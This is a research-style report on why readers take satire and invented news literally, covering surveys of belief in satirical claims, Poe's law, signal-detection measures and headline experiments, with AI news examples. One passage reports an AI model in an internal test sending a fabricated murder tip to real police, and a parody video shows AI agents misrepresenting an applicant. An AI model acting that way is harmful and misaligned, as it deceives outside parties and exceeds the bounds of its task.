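# How readers mistake satire and invented technology news for fact, and what this does to public understanding of AI risk

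## Satire, invented news and how belief is measured

In early 2025 the Russian satirical website Panorama published an invented interview in which the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, praised Soviet programmers and traced the company's code to a Soviet team from 1985. Rossiya One, a national state television channel, then reported the claim as fact, according to Gleb Bryanski of Reuters.

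Satirical news consists of invented stories written in the form of news to ridicule, not to deceive. Some readers still take it literally, and researchers in communication and psychology have studied how many do, why, and what might help them. Their findings matter for public understanding of AI because few people can check for themselves what AI systems can do or what has gone wrong with them. Readers who believe a joke about an AI system, or dismiss a true report of an accident as a joke, get a false picture of the technology. However, most of the research uses political stories, so any conclusion drawn from it about AI news is an inference.

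### Four kinds of story that readers confuse

Satire differs in intent from a fabricated story, which someone presents as true while knowing that it is not. Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023), in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, place satire at one end of a scale of intent to deceive and content fabricated to mislead and do harm at the other. Panorama sits at the satirical end because its publishers openly describe it as satire. Tangermann (2026) described a case of fabrication in technology news in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, which reported that the company that bought the site Space Daily had made up a NASA engineer and put her name on AI-generated articles. Her name was a fake source cue, meaning a piece of information about who stands behind a story.

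Readers cannot see a writer's intent, so fact-checkers judge satire by outward signs. Under its *Satire Policy*, the fact-checking site Lead Stories labels an untrue story "satire" if it is funny, mocks people or ideas, and is recognizable as a joke to a reasonable person. The site does not insist on a disclaimer, but if a funny story looks like news and mocks nobody, it wants a notice that readers can see without scrolling or clicking. It may treat a notice in a footer or on another page as a sign of deception. If another site copies a satirical article and passes it off as real, Lead Stories rates the copy "false", even if the wording is identical.

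Two cases from late 2026 are hard to classify as either satire or invented news. The Facebook page "Branson Area Breaking News" posted a made-up story that a plane missing for 13 years had turned up in a cave in the Ozark Mountains. Lead Stories' *FAKE Story Says Plane Missing 13 Years Found In Ozark Cave* (2026) noted that the page had a satire disclaimer only in its bio, which someone who sees the post in a feed has no reason to check. It is also unclear whom the story ridicules.

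Lead Stories' *Video Of AI Recruiter Job Interview With AI Agent Representing Applicant* (2026) examined the other case, a video in which a job applicant sends an AI assistant to talk to a company's AI recruiter. The assistant inflates the applicant's experience, offers to accept too low a salary and gets stuck exchanging goodbyes with the recruiter. Other accounts reposted the video as real. Its creator confirmed that it was parody and that the interview was staged, but said the AI systems' replies were unscripted. Viewers who thought the interview was real were therefore wrong about the event but partly right about how such systems behave.

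Readers can also be misled without anyone inventing a story, when people retell a hypothetical or a laboratory test as an event and drop the qualifiers. In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI Test and Operations, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI drone killed its human operator. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and its spokesperson called the story a "hypothetical thought experiment" in a statement to the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*). By then, as SEECheck's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* documents, some news outlets in south-eastern Europe had published headlines saying the drone had really killed someone, above articles that described a simulation. Hamilton later admitted that he had misspoken, but people kept sharing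 the story, according to Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023).

Readers also cannot safely assume that an AI's actions during a test have no effect outside it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) describes an internal test at the AI company Anthropic in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted made-up information about an unsolved murder to the real Philadelphia police.

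The last kind of report is true but sounds invented. In October 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI system that holds the title of minister in the Albanian cabinet, was "pregnant" with 83 children. Euronews' *Albania’s AI minister is ‘pregnant’ with 83 digital assistants, prime minister says* (2025) explained that these were to be digital assistants for members of parliament. Lacsina wrote in *Albania’s AI 'minister' Diella 'pregnant' with 83 digital children* that the scene "sounded more like satire than statecraft". The announcement was real, so a reader who dismissed it as a joke would have made the opposite mistake to Rossiya One's.

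### Poe's law

Readers often miss satire even when it is absurd. The best-known explanation is Poe's law, named after Nathan Poe, who took part in an argument about creationism on a Christian web forum in August 2005. According to Know Your Meme's *Poe's Law*, another user had remarked that a winking smiley is useful for marking sarcasm. Poe replied that "without a winking smiley or other blatant display of humor", someone would mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing. Internet users have since applied the remark to extreme views of every kind.

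There is more than one claim packed into it. The philosopher Scott Aikin (2012), in *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, separates three:

- Some people will consistently mistake parodies of religious extremism for sincere statements. Aikin regards this as close to a truism, because irony and sarcasm meet the same fate.
- For every web page that parodies religious extremism, there is at least one sincere page just as extreme. This is a claim about the supply of sincere material and not about readers.
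- Where a parody page carries no overt cue, nothing in its content can distinguish it from a sincere page.

Aikin explains what people commit themselves to when they invoke Poe's law, but does not argue that any version of it is true. Little evidence was available. Landover Baptist, a website that parodies American fundamentalism, published years of letters from angry readers who took it for a real church. The site also linked to a shop selling atheist T-shirts, so the joke was not hard to detect, and Aikin suspects that the owners left out most letters from people who had recognised the parody. The published letters show that some readers were fooled, but can't be used to estimate the proportion.

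If the text alone cannot show whether a story is satire, readers fall back on what they expect, and they can err in either direction. Aikin notes that listeners normally take a speaker to be sincere unless something marks the words as a joke, and a reader with that habit will believe satire. Readers who expect jokes can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true report. Google announced Gmail on April Fools' Day in 2004, and after the Associated Press reported the launch, readers called and wrote to tell the agency that it had fallen for a Google prank (Fortune, 2024). Aikin found a similar response in arguments about religion. When a site reported on a creationist science fair with entries such as "Pokemon prove evolution is false", many commenters on a forum about hoaxes dismissed the report as a parody, and therefore as no evidence about creationists.

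Exposing a parody does not always change minds, either. Aikin observes that people who call a page a hoax often add a link to another that is "the real thing", so they keep their low opinion of the other side even after losing the evidence for it. Something similar could happen with AI. A reader who learns that the drone killed nobody may still believe that a drone could have. The correction does not address that belief, which may be right or wrong for other reasons.

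It is unclear how far the law holds for AI news. Readers can use style cues, such as exaggeration and absurd quotations, to recognise that a text is not real news, but these cues help only to the extent that real news lacks them. They should help less when the true reports include one about a "pregnant" minister. This argument rests on a few striking cases, however, and testing it requires counting how many readers mistake satire for news.

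### Recognising, believing and sharing

Researchers who count how many people mistake satire for fact measure at least three different things: recognition (whether readers see that the text is satire), literal belief (whether they believe the claim it makes on its surface), and sharing. Headlines about how many people "fall for" satire tend to treat these as one thing, although a reader can show almost any combination of the three.

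A reader may fail to recognise an article as satire and still reject its claim as a lie or a mistake. A reader may also see that there is a joke but get its target wrong. Poulsen and colleagues give the example of Stephen Colbert, a television comedian who played a conservative pundit to mock conservatives. Many conservative viewers thought he was a real conservative making fun of liberals. People can also believe a satirical claim without having had a chance to recognise the satire, because a friend or broadcaster repeated it to them as fact. This was the case for anyone who learned of the claim about DeepSeek's Soviet code from Rossiya One.

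A study's findings therefore depend on what its participants see. Poulsen and colleagues deliberately measured belief without measuring whether people recognized satire. They took satirical headlines that had spread widely on Facebook and rewrote each one as a plain statement. One headline joked that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, when asked for details of her Green New Deal, had claimed not to speak English. The rewritten version reported that she had made that claim to avoid questions. Participants saw no source or picture, and rated each statement on a four-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

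This is a good way to measure whether people believe a claim when they see it away from the site that published it, but it cannot establish where a participant's belief came from. A person who had never seen the joke could still rate the statement true because it fitted an existing opinion of the politician. Some people also tell a survey that a claim is true only to support their side, which researchers call expressive responding. An experiment that shows people the original article, with its layout and its publisher's name, comes closer to measuring whether they can tell it is satire. The two designs can produce quite different percentages without either being wrong.

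Of the three, sharing is the easiest to count but the hardest to interpret. Poulsen and colleagues had engagement figures for each story, which add up Facebook likes, comments and shares. These totals don't separate readers who believed the story from those who passed it on as a joke or commented to complain. Even a single post can be ambiguous. After the DeepSeek spoof spread, Gennady Zyuganov, the leader of Russia's Communist Party, wrote on Telegram that the Soviet Union had been a "scientific and technological civilisation". The post later disappeared. Zyuganov probably believed the story, but the post would have served his politics even if he didn't.

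### Telling discernment from suspicion

Researchers cannot judge how well people tell true stories from false ones by measuring belief in false stories alone. A training course that leads people to reject more false stories may have taught them to tell the difference, or it may have taught them to distrust everything. To find out which, researchers also need to measure belief in true stories, and they need a way to combine the two figures.

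Researchers borrow a method from signal detection theory. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* explains that the theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator must decide whether a blip is an aircraft or static. One who reports every faint blip will miss no aircraft but raise many needless alarms, while a more cautious operator will raise few alarms but miss some aircraft. The two can differ in this way even if their eyesight is equally good.

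With news, the reader's task is to detect falsehood. A hit is a false story that the reader judges false, and a false alarm is a true story that the reader judges false. H is the proportion of false stories that are hits, and F is the proportion of true stories that are false alarms.

The theory pictures each story as giving the reader some feeling of falseness, strong or weak. True stories mostly give weak feelings and false stories stronger ones, but the two overlap, and on a graph they form two bell curves of the same width, side by side. The reader sets a cut-off somewhere along the line and answers "false" to whatever lies above it. Two quantities then describe the reader completely. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the peaks. Both follow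 from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It equals 0 for 50%, about +1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell true from false. The value of c is positive when the reader is reluctant to answer "false" and negative when the reader leans towards that answer.

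In a hypothetical example, readers judge 70% of false stories (hits) and 20% of true stories (false alarms) to be false. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842, their d′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37, and their c is −½ (0.524 − 0.842), or about +0.16. After a warning about fake news, their hits rise to 80% and their false alarms to 30%. The table compares them with a group whose hits rose by the same ten points with no increase in false alarms.

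| Readers | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| After it, more suspicious | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| After it, more discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

The suspicious readers call more stories false, but they are no better at telling true from false than they were before. A study that reported only hits, meaning false stories correctly identified, would show the same success for both groups.

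Whether the extra suspicion does harm depends on how common false stories are. In a test with equal numbers of true and false stories, the suspicious readers make exactly as many mistakes as before. But if only 5 of every 100 stories they meet in daily life are false, the warning prevents an average of half a mistake about false stories and adds nine and a half about true ones. In AI news, the true stories they disbelieve could include reports of real incidents.

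If the two bell curves differ in width, d′ can change when only the cut-off has moved, so some researchers plot hits against false alarms across all possible cut-offs and compare the curves. Satire poses a further difficulty because the scoring doesn't record whether readers recognise the joke. A reader who laughs at Panorama's interview and one who takes it for Russian propaganda both judge it false, so both score a hit.

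## Surveys of how many people believe satirical claims

Most of what researchers know about how many people believe satirical claims comes from a single survey of Americans in 2019. Poulsen and colleagues found that, on average, 7% of participants rated a claim from satire "definitely true", compared with 9% for falsehoods from other sources. Belief varied a great deal from claim to claim, however, and it is not obvious what people meant by "definitely true".

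### The 2019 panel

The researchers were tracking what Americans believed about widely shared political stories and had not set out to study satire. The polling company YouGov questioned the same group of people every two weeks for six months, in 12 waves. For each wave, the team picked the ten false political stories with the most engagement on Facebook and turned each into a plain statement. Of the resulting 120 falsehoods, 48 (40%) came from satirical sites. That share reflects how popular the satire was and doesn't measure how many readers believed it.

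The panel began with 1,204 people, but the analysis covers only 480. To compare the parties, the researchers dropped everyone who did not identify as a Democrat or a Republican. They also dropped anyone with missing answers, including everyone who skipped the last wave, the only one with questions about conspiracy thinking. Nearly half of the remaining people were 60 or older, and only 9% were under 30. Poulsen and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for the whole population, though the patterns barely changed when they left out the conspiracy questions, which let them keep more people.

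The share of people who answered "definitely true" ranged from under 3% to about 16% for satirical claims, and from under 3% to about 20% for the others. Roughly 425 people rated each claim, so chance could shift each percentage by two or three points. The highest of 48 such figures is more likely to be too high than too low.

The percentages also leave out people who leaned towards belief without being sure. On the four-point scale, where 4 is "definitely true", satirical claims had an average rating of 2.35 and other falsehoods 2.41. If 7% of the ratings for satirical claims were 4s, at least another 21% must have been 3s to produce that average. The reported spread of the ratings suggests that the share of 3s was more than a third.

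Satirical claims scored lower than other falsehoods. After allowing for differences between people and between stories, the gap was 0.068 points, about 2% of the scale. With more than 50,000 ratings, the researchers could be confident that the gap was real, but it is very small.

### How many of the answers were sincere

Some of these answers may have been expressive responding, in which people give an answer to support their side rather than because they believe it. The best-known evidence for this comes from a study of photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations. Donald Trump's voters were more likely than other people to say that the photograph of his 2017 inauguration showed more people than the one of Barack Obama's in 2009, although Obama's crowd was plainly larger. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than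 two years after Trump's inauguration and found the same effect, but smaller.

To estimate how common such answers were, Poulsen and colleagues used a similar survey they had run in the weeks after the 2020 election. It included false statements they had made up, so nobody could have read them before. About 2% to 5% of participants called each one "definitely true", with an average of 4%. The team took this as the level of expressive responding, and treated belief of 5% or less in any claim as probably insincere. The table shows the 2019 figures minus this baseline.

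| Claims | "Definitely true" | Minus the 4% average | Minus 2% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satirical, average | 7% | 3% | 2% to 5% |
| Satirical, most believed | about 16% | about 12% | 11% to 14% |
| Other falsehoods, average | 9% | 5% | 4% to 7% |
| Other falsehoods, most believed | about 20% | about 16% | 15% to 18% |

By this measure, about 3 in 100 people sincerely and confidently believed the average satirical claim, and the figure for the most widely believed claim was about 12 in 100.

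The subtraction is rough, partly because the baseline comes from a different survey, taken just after an election. The share of insincere answers also varies with the population and the question. For this reason, *Too humble for words* rejects the blogger Scott Alexander's "lizardman constant", a fixed share of people who will tell any survey that lizardmen run the earth. Far more than 4% of answers may be insincere when the claim is about a widely hated politician, and almost none when the claim is dull.

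Expressive responding also seems unlikely to account for most of the 4%. In *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025) surveyed a panel eight times during and after the 2020 campaign about invented claims, written in matched pairs with one critical of each party. Belief was similar whichever party a claim attacked, whereas people answering to support their side should endorse many more of the claims that attack the other side. Partisan bias grew modestly as the election approached and, according to Northwestern University's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, shrank soon afterwards. *Telling the truth about believing the lies?* (Berinsky, 2017) had also found only limited expressive responding, in experiments on political rumours such as the one that Obama is a Muslim.

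If few people answered just to support their side, most of the 4% probably came from careless answers and from people who had never come across the claim but thought it sounded right. The second group was sincere, so subtracting them understates sincere belief. But subtracting them makes sense for estimating how much belief satire causes, because they would have agreed with the claim even if nobody had published the joke. The remaining 3% is then a rough estimate of how many more people believe a satirical claim that has circulated than believe an invented one that has not. The estimate is rough because nobody checked whether the invented claims were as plausible as the satirical ones.

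Even a sincere "definitely true" may not express a firm belief. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2022) asked people in five surveys how certain they were of their answers to factual questions, then asked them the same questions again later. People who had been 100% certain of a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 95% the second time, compared with about 75% for people who had been 100% certain of a falsehood. Graham concludes that most such false answers are "miseducated" guesses, worked out on the spot from half-remembered information, and few of these people were deeply convinced. Some of the people who called a satirical claim "definitely true" in 2019 would probably have been less sure a few weeks later.

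### Which people believed which claims

Poulsen and colleagues also found that, across all 120 falsehoods, Republicans gave higher belief ratings than Democrats, by 0.239 points on the four-point scale. The difference between the parties was much smaller for satirical claims than for the rest. The researchers suggest that Democrats and Republicans are about equally good at understanding humour, and so at rejecting the literal claim in a joke. However, the statements contained no humour, so this explanation works only if many participants had already come across the original jokes or could guess that the statements came from jokes.

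Comparisons between the parties also need care because some people tend to agree with any survey statement. The researcher interviewed in IGCC's *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think* found this tendency to be stronger among very conservative people than among very liberal ones. Poulsen and colleagues analysed only false statements in their paper, although the wider project also covered true ones. Their results therefore can't show whether respondents were poor at telling true from false or just tended to agree.

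People usually find it easier to believe claims that make their own side look good. Across all 120 falsehoods, these flattering claims scored 0.103 points higher than politically neutral ones. The pattern reversed for satire, where participants were better at rejecting flattering claims than neutral ones. Poulsen and colleagues speculate that people find jokes at their opponents' expense funnier and so dismiss them more readily as "just a joke". This explanation again requires participants to have sensed a joke in a sentence that no longer contained one.

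Partisanship still mattered despite the reversal. Participants rated claims that harmed their own side 0.236 points lower than neutral ones, and there was no sign that satire changed this. Large gaps between the parties could therefore remain on particular claims. For example, about 20% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats rated as "definitely true" the statement that Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman, had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises Graham's later review of two decades of research on expressive responding. Taking a quarter off the 13-point gap on the Omar claim would still leave about 10 points.

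Participants who said they could generally feel what was true also gave falsehoods higher ratings, as did those who saw truth as a product of politics and those inclined to believe in conspiracies. All three links were weaker for satire. People who often read news online were slightly less likely to believe satirical claims than other falsehoods, perhaps because they knew enough about current events to notice where the satire departed from them. Age made no clear difference to belief in either kind of claim.

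The more likes, comments and shares a false story had collected on Facebook, the more people believed its claim. Engagement was the only factor more strongly linked to belief for satire than for other false stories. People generally believed satire less than other falsehoods, but this difference had disappeared at around 50,000 interactions, a modest number among these stories.

Poulsen and colleagues call this link between popularity and belief their most troubling result, but they can't tell which causes the other. Popularity may produce belief, since people tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before. *Medium of mass misinformation*, a thesis from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, reports that repetition made people rate both satirical and real headlines as more true. But believable satire may also spread further, which would give satirical sites a commercial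 reason to write jokes that people will take literally.

### The dispute over The Babylon Bee

The survey caused a public argument in 2019, more than three years before the full analysis appeared. That July, the fact-checking site Snopes examined a story from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, and the Bee read the wording as an accusation of deliberate deception. The Bee's lawyers sent a demand letter and Snopes changed the wording, according to PJ Media's *Babylon Bee Vows to Fight Back After Snopes Doubles Down on Critique* (2019). In August, Snopes republished an article in which Garrett, Bond and Poulsen described their early results.

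That article, also published by Ohio State University as *Too many people think satirical news is real*, gave figures by party. For eight of the 23 claims from the Bee, at least 15% of Republicans were confident that the claim was true. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe the nine claims from The Onion, a satirical site without the Bee's conservative slant. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law. The researchers recommended clear satire labels, which had made people in their own experiments less likely to believe satirical claims.

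Some coverage overstated the problem. Campus Reform's *Babylon Bee fires back at profs pushing satire ‘flagging’ system* put the share of Republicans who believed the Bee's satire at 19% to 28%. Those percentages can describe only the most widely believed claims, because belief in 15 of the 23 was below 15%.

Kyle Mann, the Bee's editor-in-chief, called the survey "horrible". He objected that the researchers had paraphrased the stories, when the wording of a joke is what tells readers that it is one. Real readers also see the site's name, its tagline and a silly doctored picture. The Washington Examiner (2019) made the same case by printing three of the survey's statements beside the original headlines:

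- The Bee's headline had CNN declaring, "God Allowed The Mueller Report To Test Our Unshakable Faith In Collusion". In the survey, the CNN anchor Anderson Cooper said that no evidence would change his belief that Trump had colluded with Russia.
- "Nation Awaits Apology From Media That Pushed Fake News Story For Two Years" became a statement that most Americans thought major media companies should apologise for their reporting on collusion.
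- The Bee had Omar asking, "If Israel Is So Innocent, Then Why Do They Insist On Being Jews?" The survey turned her question into the statement about hostility.

The critics were right that the changes could matter. The joke about CNN depends on its religious language, and without that language the statement describes an ordinary stubborn journalist. The second statement concerns public opinion rather than an event, so a participant who hadn't seen a poll could only guess. But the Examiner went too far when it wrote that the rewording had predetermined the result. The researchers reworded all 48 satirical claims, yet fewer than 3% of participants were sure that the least believed one was true.

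The 2019 article invited some of this criticism by saying that members of both parties "failed to recognize that The Babylon Bee is satire", when the survey had not asked respondents to identify satire. The 2023 paper is more careful on this point.

Poulsen and colleagues worded the satirical claims plainly so that they could include people who had come across a claim only second-hand, and compare satire with other falsehoods. They concede that this wording may have made the claims more plausible and led them to overestimate belief.

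This weakness affects some of the survey's findings more than others. Removing the jokes from a satirical claim makes it more believable, while plain wording has much less effect on a serious falsehood. If the survey had kept the jokes, the gap in belief between satire and other falsehoods would probably have been wider, so the finding that people believed satire less is fairly reliable.

The 7% could be far above or far below the rate at which readers misread satire, because nobody asked the participants which articles they had seen. If a fifth of the public saw a satirical article and a quarter of those readers took it literally, belief in its claim would rise by only five percentage points across the population, and the article would look almost harmless in a survey.

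### Other years, countries and subjects

No later survey of belief in a broad set of satirical claims has come to light, nor has any from outside the United States. A YouGov poll of 1,516 American adults found that people misjudged whether headlines were real or fake a third of the time on average, but it was not a test of satire. Evidence from other countries consists mostly of individual cases. The Jakarta Post's *No joke across globe satire morphs into misinformation* (2022) describes fact-checkers around the world who regard satire as a leading source of misinformation, and readers who believe articles that carry a clear disclaimer. However, fact-checkers see the satire that has misled people, so their experience can't show how often readers recognize satire.

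There also appears to be no survey of belief in satire about science or technology. The nearest work, *All Scientists Forced to Retire After Realizing the Science Is Now Settled* (Hellmann, 2025), analysed the Bee's articles on climate change but did not measure what readers believed. It found that most of the articles attacked politicians, activists and scientists rather than the scientific evidence.

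Any estimate of how many people believe satire about AI must therefore be inferred from surveys about political claims, and it could be too high or too low. Poulsen and colleagues point out that people who don't know the events behind a joke are unlikely to notice where it departs from the facts. If fewer people follow AI than follow national politics, more of them may accept a false claim about it. But a joke about a chatbot gives most people less reason to take sides than one about Ilhan Omar, which should reduce both partisan belief and expressive responding.

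Graham's surveys suggest that guessing would be a serious problem in any survey of belief in AI satire. Some participants claimed to be completely certain that lasers work by focusing sound waves or that electrons are larger than atoms, although no political party gains from either idea. People would probably guess just as confidently about AI. A survey would therefore need invented control claims that are as plausible as the satirical ones but were never published, to separate the effect of the satire from what people would have guessed anyway.

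## Reading experiments on why satire and invented news are taken literally

A survey can show that people believe a satirical claim, but not whether they misread the satire itself. Researchers can test that only by showing people a headline, an article or a video clip and asking what they make of it. There are surprisingly few such experiments, given how often journalists write about readers falling for The Onion. Most participants were students or volunteers.

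### How readers get a joke, and where they go wrong

To understand a satirical story, a reader must notice that something in it conflicts with what they know, reject the literal claim, and work out what the writer is mocking. Raskin's theory of verbal humour, which West and Horvitz (2019) summarise in *Reverse-Engineering Satire*, describes a similar process for jokes in general. A funny text fits two conflicting "scripts", which are concepts with their everyday associations. For example, one script may be possible and the other impossible, or one normal and the other abnormal. The audience starts with the likelier script, the punchline rules it out, and after a moment's confusion they find the other.

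Readers cannot notice that a story contradicts a fact they don't know. *Fake or Real?* (Saadany, Mohamed and Orăsan, 2020) describes a case from September 2015, when Egyptian army helicopters killed 12 people in a convoy of Mexican tourists after mistaking them for terrorists. Days later, two well-known Egyptian talk-show hosts announced that Mexico's president fully understood, since Egypt had a right to defend itself. Government supporters thanked him on Twitter, calling him "Henrico Iglassios". Mexico had no president by that name, and the statement came from Al-Ahram Al-Mexici, a site that parodies Egypt's main state newspaper. The name was an obvious clue for readers who knew who the real president was, but others could only ask whether a president would dismiss the deaths of his own citizens.

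Other readers notice that a story is outrageous and believe it anyway, because real news can be outrageous too. *Medium of mass misinformation* recounts how, in 2012, a politician attacked the American healthcare organisation Planned Parenthood for building an eight-billion-dollar "Abortionplex". The source was a satirical article several months old. Its exaggeration should have shown that it was satire, but to someone who already thought badly of Planned Parenthood, it was further evidence against the organisation.

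A reader can also see that a text is a joke and mistake its target, as many viewers of Stephen Colbert did.

### Editing Onion headlines until they sound serious

West and Horvitz used an online game called Unfun.me to study how readers notice satire. One player received a headline from The Onion and tried to make it pass for real news while changing as few words as possible. Other players moved a slider between 0% and 100% to show how strongly they believed a headline came from a serious outlet. They rated the edited headlines along with unedited ones from The Onion and nine major news sites.

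A player who gave an unedited headline a probability p of being serious scored log(p) if it was serious and log(1 − p) if it was satirical, so players maximized their expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Editors scored √(r × s), where r was the average rating of the edited headline and s was its similarity to the original, measured in words. An editor therefore scored nothing for replacing the joke with an unrelated serious headline or for leaving the joke intact.

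One of the originals was The Onion's headline "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder". Replacing "God" with "Bob Dylan" produces a headline that could run in any newspaper, so the joke depends on one word. West and Horvitz call the mechanism false analogy. God and Bob Dylan are both unpredictable. Unpredictability in a human can be a symptom that might lead to a diagnosis, but believers take it as a sign of perfection in God, so no diagnosis follows. The headline mentions neither unpredictability nor a human patient, so the reader has to supply both. Readers can recognize the joke because nearly everyone knows that God doesn't see psychiatrists.

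A third of the edited headlines differed from the original by a single word and 57% by at most two, although the scoring encouraged small changes and not all of them succeeded. Changing "spilling" to "drilling" was enough to remove the humour from "BP ready to resume oil spilling". Where replacing one phrase removed the humour, that phrase was a noun phrase in 89% of cases, and it came at the end of the headline more often than chance would predict. Someone who reads only the first half of a headline may therefore miss the joke.

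The table gives the ratings for headlines that at least two players had rated.

| Headlines | Most raters said serious | Raters split evenly | Most raters said satirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Onion, unedited | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| Major news sites, unedited | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| The Onion, edited | 36% | 32% | 32% |

Most headlines had exactly two raters, so the 8% are mostly headlines that both raters misjudged, and a single reader is wrong more often than that. If half of the ratings in the evenly split group were mistakes, players misjudged about a fifth of the satirical headlines and about a quarter of the real ones. With satire as the signal to detect, these error rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and almost no response bias.

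Some headlines were harder than others. On average, two players were both wrong about 8% of the satirical ones. Since each player erred a fifth of the time, that figure would have been roughly 5% if all the satirical headlines had been equally difficult. One that fooled people was "Baltimore looking for safer city to host Super Bowl parade", which describes nothing impossible. Players also mistook a genuine headline about a beer, "Schlitz returns, drums up nostalgic drinkers", for a joke.

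These rates don't apply directly to everyday reading. The players knew that some headlines were satirical and that they were being scored, whereas someone scrolling through a feed isn't told to expect satire. On the other hand, people who see an Onion story outside the game usually also see a picture and the site's name.

Bedard and Schoenthaler (2018), in *Satire or Fake News*, asked volunteers to sort screenshots of news posts by type, including satirical, fake, biased and credible. On average they identified 46.5% of the satirical articles, although 69.4% of them thought they could recognise satire. The sample came largely from students' own social media contacts, so the percentages are weak evidence about the public. The other 53.5% of answers were not all cases of literal belief, since anyone who labelled a satirical post "fake news" had rejected its claim. The focus groups are more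 informative. First-year students had little confidence in their answers unless they already knew about the event or the source. One participant classed a Smithsonian magazine post about Mount Everest as satire because "it seems like click bait".

*Modeling Satirical Uptake Using Discourse Processing Methods* (2022) extended the approach from headlines to news articles. Its two experiments timed people as they read satirical and serious texts that differed only minimally. Participants then rated how sincere and funny each text was and whether they agreed with it. Their perceptions of the two kinds of text differed significantly in both experiments, so changing a few words can alter how people interpret an entire article.

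### Seeing the joke but missing the target

People can recognise comedy without agreeing on what it means, as Colbert's audience shows. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 students at a Midwestern university a three-minute clip from The Colbert Report. Colbert, playing a conservative pundit and keeping a straight face throughout, interviewed the left-wing radio host Amy Goodman about the Iraq war. He introduced her as a "super liberal lefty" and told her that conservatives were right and liberals wrong.

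Conservative students found Colbert about as funny as liberal students did. But the more conservative they were, the more they agreed that he "pretends to be joking but really means what he says" and that he personally disliked liberals. In an interview with WNYC Studios, LaMarre rejected the conclusion in some press reports that conservatives were too dim to notice the satire. LaMarre said they understood that Colbert was parodying a conservative but believed his real target was liberal thinking.

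The questionnaire can't fully confirm this explanation, because it combined three answers into one score for how much participants thought Colbert meant what he said. Someone who thought he was mocking liberals through a comic character could get the same score as someone who took him for an ordinary pundit with a sense of humour. The finding about funniness is also uncertain. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 40% chance of detecting a small effect, so conservatives may have found the clip slightly funnier or slightly less funny.

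Background factors such as sex, age and viewing habits accounted for about 17% of the variation in whether students thought Colbert meant what he said, and political views added only another 6%. Men were much less likely than women to think he meant it. So were students who watched the show more often, perhaps because they had learned how the character worked.

LaMarre and colleagues attribute the difference between conservatives and liberals to ambiguity. They argue that when a comedian never breaks character, viewers interpret the ambiguity in line with what they would like to be true. This is plausible, but the study could not test it because every student watched the same clip. A test would have needed a second group who saw Colbert step out of character, to see whether the political difference shrank.

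### Why style cues help so little with a single story

Readers who don't know the facts might hope to recognise satire or fabrication by the writing. Computer comparisons of large sets of articles find differences. *This Just In* (Horne and Adalı, 2017) compared 75 real, 75 fabricated and 75 satirical stories about American politics. On average, the real stories were longer and had longer words, more quotations and more nouns. Satirical and fabricated stories both used more adverbs and more words in capitals. Satire stood out for swearing and for using "I" and "you".

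Fabricated stories differed most from real ones in their titles, which were longer and packed with names and claims. One headline about Hillary Clinton's emails included money laundering, perjury and several sex crimes. Horne and Adalı conclude that the writers were aiming at people who never read past the title. They also describe the body text of fabricated stories as repetitive, but their measure, the number of different words divided by the total, was higher for fabricated stories than for real ones, which indicates less repetition.

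Horne and Adalı tested how useful these differences were by training a simple program to sort stories using only four features at a time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Comparison | Accuracy from the body text | Accuracy from the title |
|---|---|---|
| Satirical or real | 91% | 75% |
| Fabricated or real | 71% | 78% |
| Satirical or fabricated | 67% | 55% |

A reader couldn't easily match the program's 91% accuracy. Its features included the article's length and number of nouns, which people don't normally count while reading. All the satire came from six publications, so the program may partly have learned their house styles. Accuracy was also much lower for titles alone, which are all that many people see.

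Telling satire from fabrication is harder still. In *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire*, Levi, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on 283 fabricated and 203 satirical stories. They scored it from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines how much of the target category a program finds with how often its verdicts are right. The model scored 0.78 with the headline and body together and 0.61 with the headline alone, compared with 0.59 for a program that always answered "satire". Satirical articles tended to be harder to read than fabricated ones and to use "I" more often, which agrees with Horne and Adalı.

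Real stories contain more quotations than fabricated ones on average, but many real stories contain few, and a careful fabricator can invent as many as the story needs. If 5 of every 100 stories were fabricated, even a reader who matched the program's 71% on both real and fabricated stories would reject about 31 stories, of which fewer than 4 would be fabricated.

Satirists also copy the habits of real journalism on purpose. Saadany and colleagues counted stock phrases of Arabic reporting, such as attributions to a spokesman, in 3,185 satirical and 3,710 real articles and found no significant difference in how often they occurred. Their best program still separated the two sets with 98.6% accuracy, so the texts differed in other ways.

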